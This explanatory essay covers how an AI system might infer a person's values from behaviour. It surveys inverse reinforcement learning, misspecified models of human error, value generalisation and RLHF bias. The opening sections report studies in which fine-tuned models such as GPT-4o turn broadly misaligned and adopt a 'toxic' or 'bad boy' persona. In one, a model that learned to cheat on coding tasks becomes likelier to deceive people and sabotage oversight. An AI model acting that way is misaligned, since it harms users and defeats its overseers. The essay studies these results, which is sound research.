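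An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits the last row of the table quite well. They took a copy of GPT-4o that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it again on good answers. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar number of good answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. But the copy retrained only on good health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code, so it had become something like "bad on code only".

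Emergent misalignment may be one case of a wider tendency. "Weird Generalization", also by Betley and colleagues (2025), describes other models that learned a narrow behaviour in fine-tuning and then behaved differently across a much wider range of situations.

### Does more of the same data help?

If uncertainty about the goal comes from too small a sample, more data of the same kind should make a wrong goal less likely. For emergent misalignment, the evidence mostly points the other way. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on narrow bad data and compared how well each fitted that data with how it answered unrelated questions. In most cases, a better fit went with more misalignment, although the same improvement in fit had less effect as the fit got better.

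They also tested whether a model could learn the bad data without the wider damage. They trained on risky financial advice, using five schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. Among models that fitted the advice equally well, none was meaningfully better aligned than another. The small differences in alignment shrank with more test questions, as chance differences would. A harmless solution may still exist, since they varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset.

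Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 answers and varied the share that were wrong. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) were wrong. With code, it took 75% (4,500). More bad examples strengthened the wrong generalisation, while good answers to the same kinds of question held it back. When only 5% of the answers were bad, the model's answers to the 44 test questions showed no misalignment, but a pattern inside the network associated with misaligned behaviour had already become more active.

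*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the format of the training data as well as the quality of the answers. The medical, financial and sports datasets that produce strong misalignment all consist of people asking for advice, whereas the insecure code dataset does not. The researchers rewrote the prompts for bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and insecure code, changing the format but not the content. Format alone could make a large difference to how effectively the training caused misalignment. This is hard to explain if the model simply infers the values behind the examples, because the same bad answer implies the same values in either format.

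Zhang and colleagues collected human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and made two datasets, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and one with the lowest-voted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Since the highest-voted answers also had some effect, part of the misalignment may come from forgetting. Companies train their models to be safe before anyone fine-tunes them, and later training on different material can overwrite some of that safety training.

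Forgetting safety training can't fully explain broad misalignment, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version.

### Characters the model has already met

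Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the source of the change. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models and tested the effect of turning each one up. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

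The researchers call the strongest of these features "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to the speech of morally dubious characters. When the researchers turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long sarcastic passages of bad advice.

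This suggests that a small dataset can select a goal or personality the model has already learned, which takes much less information than teaching it a new one. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training, a model learns from a huge collection of text to predict the words of many different characters. Some of those characters would give bad advice about cars. Making one of them more prominent is a quick way to fit the fine-tuning data, but the same character would also recommend robbing a bank.

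Fine-tuning on written answers gives a model a lot of information about how to behave, while reinforcement learning gives it only a single number for each answer. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning still caused misalignment. They take this as further evidence that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and perhaps already represented in the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the role of the starting model by comparing, question by question, how harmless a misaligned model's answers were with how harmless the original pretrained model's answers were. On 1,414 everyday questions the correlation averaged 0.30, which would account for about 9% of the variation. The internal activity that each question had caused before fine-tuning accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. So both the starting model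 and the fine-tuning data mattered, and different datasets misaligned different answers.

Pretraining on thousands of recipes, medical pages and stories about allergies could give Ana's assistant the same head start as watching thousands of other households. Such text also covers situations that never arise in her kitchen, so it can reduce coverage ambiguity.

But the same text also describes careless and spiteful hosts. If the record contains many evenings when Ana serves her friend the dressing with peanut oil, a model could fit them by making a careless host more prominent, and it might then be careless about undercooked chicken too. This extrapolates from the advice experiments, none of which involved learning a real person's values. Their datasets were also deliberately made consistently wrong, whereas Ana's mistakes would be scattered among many good dinners.

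It isn't clear that emergent misalignment involves goals in the same sense as CoinRun. The CoinRun agent steered towards something in a new situation. The language models mostly answered questions, and a model that recommends robbing a bank isn't carrying out a plan to rob one. But a questionnaire can miss changes in how a model acts. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but had become more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

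### Knowing what people value and acting on it

People disagree about whether language models' familiarity with human values makes the older worries out of date. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argues that those worries should be revised. He argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long held that it is very hard to make a powerful AI safe.

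Barnett distinguishes three ways an AI system might relate to human values. It might understand what people value without revealing it. It might give people a function they can use to get reasonable answers about how good an outcome is. Or it might care about those values, in the sense of acting to promote them. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to describe the second and third as hard, though he doesn't claim they expected AI systems to be ignorant of human values. He also argues that GPT-4 had made good progress on the second. It answered ethical questions sensibly, with judgement approaching that of an average person, and it generally did what he intended and not just what he literally asked.

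According to Barnett, the MIRI researchers reply that people have misread the argument. They say the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's answers are no evidence that it does. Barnett admits that his summary is a caricature and may be unfair, but he points out that Soares wrote in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. Barnett also quotes Bensinger as accepting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI systems to handle language so well so early.

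Barnett's evidence is fairly persuasive on the narrower historical question, and it also matters for inferring values from behaviour. If someone described to GPT-4 the evenings when Ana served the peanut-oil dressing, it would probably suggest that she hadn't read the label, as most people would. The model can do this because human writing contains excuses, apologies, complaints and advice as well as descriptions of what people do, and these show what counts as a mistake. A record from a kitchen camera contains very little of this information.

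One objection is that a function good enough for answering questions may not be good enough to maximise. A commenter on the essay argued that stronger optimisation requires a more exactly specified objective, so values specified only as well as an ordinary person's conscious judgement would lead to bad results if a system optimised them much harder than humans do. Suppose the function badly overrates one dinner in 10,000. Someone who tested it on 100 random dinners would have about a 1% chance of noticing. A planner that searched 100,000 dinners for the highest score would find about ten overrated ones and probably choose one of them.

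Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand judgement much better than a human's, because Yudkowsky's own early essay described the target as the judgements "you would make". But Barnett's essay also describes the problem as specifying a function that someone can optimise safely. GPT-4 may have come close to matching ordinary judgements without meeting that second standard. Whether a function meets it depends on how hard another system searches for errors in the function.

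Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model can know what people value and still act against it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers see how they describe their own role. Wang and colleagues trained one such model, OpenAI's o3-mini, by rewarding it for insecure code or wrong advice. It then sometimes adopted what its reasoning called a "bad boy persona", and the reasoning also mentioned other names such as "AntiGPT". A model that labels its own behaviour as bad has evidently kept some knowledge of what people consider good. Training on 120 examples of secure code was also enough to repair a misaligned model, and it seems unlikely that so few examples of code could have taught it that robbing banks is wrong.

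This fits MIRI's view that understanding human values doesn't guarantee acting on them. It doesn't contradict Barnett, who never claimed that GPT-4 cared about those values. But it exposes a weakness in relying on a model's answers, because answers are also behaviour that fine-tuning can change. GPT-4o gave sensible advice about money, but after it was fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank. A developer could keep an unmodified copy to judge outcomes while another system did the planning. Later fine-tuning wouldn't damage that copy, but a planner could still search for its mistakes.

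## What assumptions beyond behaviour can narrow the values down?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and a preference for short explanations aren't enough to separate Ana's values from her mistakes, so her assistant needs further assumptions. These could be about how people make mistakes or how their values fit together. The assistant could also use what Ana tells it, but it would then have to assume something about how her words relate to what she wants.

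### When the model of the person is wrong

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of the hypotheses it allows is true. A learner with a misspecified model of people can predict them well and still be wrong about what they want. In a 2017 post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen.

The learner may misjudge what counts as an action. Suppose it watches a video in which someone attacks a pilot, and the pilot hits back by reflex. If the software that labels the video records the blow as a choice, the learner will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. It can't check the label because it never observes the mental process that led to the blow.

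A learner may also misjudge what the person knew. For example, someone who wants a drink may walk to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will wrongly infer that she wanted a walk.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal, but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, gets only 98 right. Choosing the more accurate model therefore gives the worse account of her values. The mistake shows up when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

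Steinhardt and Evans also ran a numerical example. A woman has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last possible day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A second model allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and it never assigns this conclusion a high probability.

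A model that doesn't allow for mistakes implies that Ana likes burnt onions one evening in ten. Adding each kind of mistake makes the model more realistic, but it also adds another way to explain the same dinners, so more sets of values fit them.

### Learning the mistakes from data

A learner could try to discover a person's mistakes instead of choosing a list of them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by modelling the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions.

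In the first setting, the learner has the person's rewards for some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, it has none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others looked only a short way ahead, misjudged risks, or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, for 12 in all. Each score below is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward function.

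| Simulated person | Network that assumes perfect planning | Network that assumes noisy rationality | Network that learns the planner from known rewards | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Overconfident about risks | 88% | 71% | 82% | 98% |
| Noisily rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy, gives in to temptation | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

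The second setting, with no known rewards, averaged 85 to 86%. Learning the planner therefore did better on average than assuming the wrong one with the same kind of network. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network at all. When the person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation reached 98%, while both learned planners reached about 87%.

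That comparison slightly understates how well the learned planners did. The exact calculation scored below 50% on four of the six noisy people, so across all 12 it did worse than either learned version. The results support using an exact model when we know how a person errs and learning the planner otherwise.

A more worrying result in their appendix comes from a version of the network that started from scratch, without first learning to imitate a perfect planner. When the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted the simulated people's actions better than any other, with an accuracy of 62 to 73%. No other version exceeded 64%. Yet acting on the reward functions it inferred earned only about 3% of the maximum reward. Nothing in its training distinguished a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its opposite. The network could therefore predict actions well without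 the assumption that people are roughly competent, but it needed that assumption to infer useful values.

Later work has mostly made progress by making more assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who want the same thing but look ahead by different, unknown amounts, as Ana and her impatient sister do. More reward functions fit the experts' behaviour when the learner doesn't know how patient each expert is. The paper's two algorithms learn one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each expert.

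Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what people fail to notice. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, each with different tendencies to overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, they could estimate the tendencies for ice and cones well. The tendency for parked cars was harder to estimate because hitting one carries a 100-point penalty, so even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars usually attend to them, and the tendency has little effect on their driving. In a more realistic traffic simulator, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three other tendencies.

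Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by supposing that she likes it. It couldn't, at least with the few extra rewards they allowed. The best-fitting imitation drove more erratically and largely avoided one of the two ice patches, whereas the original driver crossed both about equally often. So a mistake can produce behaviour that a simple set of values doesn't reproduce. But they gave the learner the drivers' rewards, and they leave inferring rewards and biases together, and testing on real people, to future work.

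Another approach is to assume that people get better with practice. If Ana always checks labels after finding the peanut oil, her later evenings are better evidence of what she wants than her earlier ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that an observer can use this assumption with a simple rule. Suppose Ana repeatedly chooses among the same dishes, and her total shortfall after T dinners is at most √T points, or 100 points after 10,000 dinners. An observer who always guesses that her latest choice is the best one will fall short by at most 101 points over those dinners. As before, this reveals only which dish she prefers, not by how much. The assumption also implies that every lasting change is an improvement, so an observer would mistake a new bad habit for evidence of what she values.

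### How wrong can the model be?

No model of Ana's mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in her inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can, but also identifies conditions under which it provably can't.

Their bad case depends on a very peculiar person. Suppose Ana sets the amount of chilli with a dial that runs from 0 to 1. She likes mild food, but she is oddly attracted to a range of settings 10⁻¹⁵ wide at the very top of the dial. She is a billion times as likely to choose a setting in that range as the assistant's model predicts. Even so, she chooses one only about once in a million dinners, so the model is almost perfect. But if the only dinner the assistant has seen is one with the dial at the top, it will conclude that she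 loves very hot food.

Hong and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for any set of recorded actions, as long as the actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. However small the error in the model, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half of the largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

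Their good case gives an upper limit. If θ is the true list of weights in Ana's reward function and θ̂ is the inferred list, the expected squared error is at most

E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between Ana's behaviour and the model).

The average is over the situations Ana gets into. The number c measures how sharply the probability of her actions responds to her weights. If c is 1 and the model's error is 0.02 nats, the squared error in the weights is at most 0.04, so the weights are typically off by up to about 0.2. Halving that requires reducing the model's error to a quarter of its size, because the limit applies to the squared error in the weights.

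The theorem requires c to be above zero, which roughly means that as a weight rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. This condition can fail in ordinary cases. For example, a market might sell a hot dish worth θ to Ana and a mild one worth 10 − θ, while dinner at home is worth 6. She goes to the market if θ is below 4, stays at home if it is between 4 and 6, and goes to the market again if it is above 6.

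The condition also fails for the allergy, because it has to hold in every situation, and Ana's weight on serving the friend peanuts has no effect on what she does on an evening without him. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data are enough to identify the reward, so their limit covers only errors about the values that Ana's behaviour reveals.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model improved. They tried people who overestimate their control over events, people who don't look far enough ahead, and people who are still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this behaviour into the model, it estimated more accurately where the players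 wanted to land. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by blending in an imitation of the players that they already had, whereas someone modelling Ana would first have to find her mistakes.

Loose assumptions about the values themselves may not do much to make up for a poor model of people's mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses wrong models of behaviour while allowing for every possible reward function, and reports that adding prior knowledge about the true reward leaves the analysis largely unchanged. Some researchers propose a more specific assumption about how one value leads to another.

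### Working out unseen values from seen ones

People care about far more than they can demonstrate through their behaviour. Most would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, for example, but very few have ever been in that situation. A learner therefore has to predict the values it can't observe. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalisation problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), and he doubts that statistics alone can solve it. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like because it has data on many similar listeners, but nobody has data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

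His solution is that most values serve other values. He is highly confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and the cousin presumably wants to be healthy. He builds on *Bayesian theory of mind*, a method that treats people as acting on beliefs and desires and uses probability to reason back from what they do. He extends it to reason from one value to another. The value V of an outcome o is

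V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. The impact on some other outcome x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't, with probabilities taken from the person's own beliefs.

This can give the assistant an answer about the peanuts before the friend has ever come to dinner. Suppose Ana always checks that chicken is cooked through when she has guests. Checking costs her 1 point of effort, and without it one such dinner in 50 would put a guest in hospital. Keeping a guest out of hospital must then be worth at least 50 points to her. Now suppose she believes that peanuts would put her friend in hospital half the time, and that he would otherwise be fine. The impact of serving them is

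(−50 × ½) − (−50 × 0) = −25.

If peanut noodles are worth 3 points for taste and cost, their total value is at most −22, far below the peanut-free curry's 2. The peanut weight could take any value when the assistant treated it as a separate number, but the assistant can now infer it from how Ana treats chicken.

The answer depends on why she checks the chicken. If she fears a lawsuit, she has the same reason to protect the friend, but not if she just dislikes the texture of undercooked meat. She may also think that adults should look after their own allergies. The assistant has to know her beliefs as well, because an allergy she has never heard of can't affect her choices.

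A further difficulty is distinguishing what a person values for its own sake from what she values as a means. De Font-Reaulx criticises IRL for getting this wrong. When Miriam has a flu vaccination, an IRL system may infer that she likes being vaccinated, and so fail to infer that she wants to avoid flu. But behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to make this distinction, as with the Ana who likes curry and the Ana who likes soaking beans. His method can use the structure of a person's values once it is known, but much of that structure has to come from general knowledge about people.

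The method is weakest for values that don't derive from anything else, which the term r(o) represents. Suppose Ana won't cook rabbit because she kept one as a child. An assistant that knows she likes cheap, healthy, tasty food will predict that she would enjoy rabbit. Values tied to a context are easier to infer if the assistant knows the context. If Ana serves no wine when her brother visits, the assistant can work out why once it learns that he has stopped drinking. De Font-Reaulx uses such personal circumstances as an argument against statistical methods, but his own method needs the same information.

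His argument is strongest for the biggest risks. A catastrophe would damage so many things people care about that a learner can know they would oppose it without knowing all their values. He gives no experiment to show how well this works. He also leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, such as a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

### Judging people by type

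People also seem to fill gaps by assuming that someone like them in one way will be like them in others. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested this in an online game with 150 UK adults. Players scored points for collecting coloured gems and watched simulated characters who either shared their scoring rules or had different ones.

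When the gems were hidden, 63 of 72 players followed the character who had earlier gone for the same gems they wanted. When all the gems were new and nobody had told the players what they were worth, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still followed that character.

In a harder test, the other 78 players saw that a new character made the same choices as the like-minded one, but never saw how the new character's tastes compared with their own. In the first round, 52 of the 78 followed the new character. In the second, only 41 did, about the number expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that some players were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

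Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that people sort others into groups with similar rewards, so that someone's group serves as a compressed description of what they want. Their experiment is compatible with this but didn't test it directly. Only 16 of the 78 players mentioned this strategy when they explained their choices, and players may have thought some characters were more skilled, although the instructions told them otherwise.

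Grouping could help Ana's assistant a lot. If 19 out of 20 hosts who check their chicken also keep peanuts away from allergic guests, the assistant can start with odds of 19 to 1 that she cares about their safety. But grouping works worst for the values that set her apart from the people she resembles. Her refusal to cook rabbit would look like a mistake if most careful hosts cook it.

### Are human values a simple idea?

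The calculations about Ana's friend assumed that each of her values adds to the length of her description. The alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned this kind of assumption in his essay *Alignment by Default* (2020). He considers the possibility that human values are a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it usefully summarises the world. "Tree" is a standard example, because a system that learned to predict photographs would probably come to represent trees even if no one told it the word. If "what people value" is a similar concept, a system that has learned a lot about the world may already have it, and a small amount of further training could direct the system towards it.

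The opposing view is that human values are too complex for a short description. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this with a list that includes fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a steady supply of HBO series. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that leaving out even one value could ruin the result. For instance, a future designed without regard to boredom might repeat a single excellent experience for ever.

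The two views differ on which hypothesis is simplest. Suppose each of Ana's 20 values takes 30 bits to write out, and a learner that already has the concept can refer to "what Ana values" in 15 bits.

| Goal | Written out value by value | Using a concept the learner already has |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Ana values | 600 bits | 15 bits |
| Everything except her friend's safety | 570 bits | 45 bits |

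If the learner has to write out each value, leaving one out shortens the description by 30 bits, so a simplicity prior favours the incomplete goal. But if the learner already has a concept that covers all the values, it can refer to that concept, and leaving one out adds 30 bits because the exception has to be specified. The same prior then favours the complete goal, even before the learner has seen any behaviour that depends on that value.

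Both sides could be right about the length of a description of values from scratch. A tree is also very complicated to specify atom by atom. They disagree about what a learner can infer about values without further information once it understands the world. De Font-Reaulx takes a middle position, since he rejects the claim that values are irreducibly complex but keeps a term for what people value for its own sake. He doesn't say how many such values there are.

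Even if Wentworth is right, other concepts may be just as natural. "What Ana praises" and "what Ana usually does" are also easy to refer to. Suppose someone labels 100 dinners as good or bad and gets three wrong. A learner that uses "what Ana values", and expects 3% of labels to be wrong, needs about 19 bits to account for the errors. A learner that models the labeller, including the errors, doesn't need those bits, but might need 50 extra bits to describe how the labeller goes wrong. With 100 labels, "what Ana values" gives the shorter explanation. With 1,000 labels and 30 errors, accounting for the errors takes about 194 bits, so modelling the labeller gives the shorter one. If the errors follow a pattern, then, more labels can move the learner away from the right concept.

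Language models that answer ethical questions sensibly have probably learned a usable concept of human values from text. Emergent misalignment suggests that training can still select something else the model has learned.

### When Ana explains herself

Some evidence about values comes from sources other than ordinary choices. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour very well across many imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that even unlimited data from such situations wouldn't lead standard IRL methods to his true values. People judge cases like his using what they know about addiction. If Bob also says he wishes he had never started, that is a reason to think he doesn't value smoking, though he might say so only to please his doctor.

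How strongly a stated reason counts as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it weren't true. Ana is asked about the peanut oil in the salad dressing, and says that she didn't read the label. Suppose she would say this 90% of the time if it was an oversight. With her friend at the table, she might also say it 60% of the time if she had knowingly put taste first, because the truth would be embarrassing. Her answer then favours the oversight by only 1.5 to 1. If she would tell that lie only 10% of the time when alone with the assistant, the same answer given in private favours the oversight by 9 to 1. The assistant can't tell from the words alone which ratio applies, so it needs a model of when Ana is honest. It also needs a model of how well she understands herself, since she may sincerely believe that she forgot to look when part of her preferred not to know.

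Corrections raise the same problem. Suppose Ana takes a bottle of peanut oil out of the assistant's reach before her friend arrives. She may be protecting him, or saving the oil for tomorrow's noodles. If the assistant knows she has just read the label, the first explanation becomes much more likely. A correction also shows only what she noticed. If the assistant uses the oil while she is out of the room, her silence doesn't show that she approves.

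*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, already relies on a simple model of how those people choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the standard method uses one fixed number, β, for how consistently people choose the better answer. The method therefore treats their errors as uniform random noise, even when the errors come from a systematic bias. The paper proposes varying β so that less trustworthy judgements count for less.

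Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 point, but the learner doesn't know which, and a rater chooses the first. With β at 1, that choice favours the first answer by about 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1, it favours it by only about 1.1 to 1. Lowering β is useful if the learner can tell which judgements to distrust, but it only weakens a biased judgement without correcting it. If raters reliably prefer longer answers, enough votes will still teach the learner that length is valuable. Someone also has to decide whether a preference for length is a bias or a taste.

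Steinhardt and Evans mention the more general assumption that people's decisions tend to reflect their values better when they spend more time on them, consult experts or try out the options first. This gives the assistant a way to choose between Ana's conflicting answers without a complete theory of her mistakes. They add that turning the idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult. The assumption can also fail for people who think at length to justify what they had already decided.

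Even fairly weak assumptions about honesty can help. If each of Ana's explanations favours the truth by only 1.5 to 1, and they are independent, 12 of them together favour it by about 130 to 1. But if the same embarrassment shapes all of them, they aren't independent, and the assistant would learn more from one explanation given in private than from another 12 at the dinner table.
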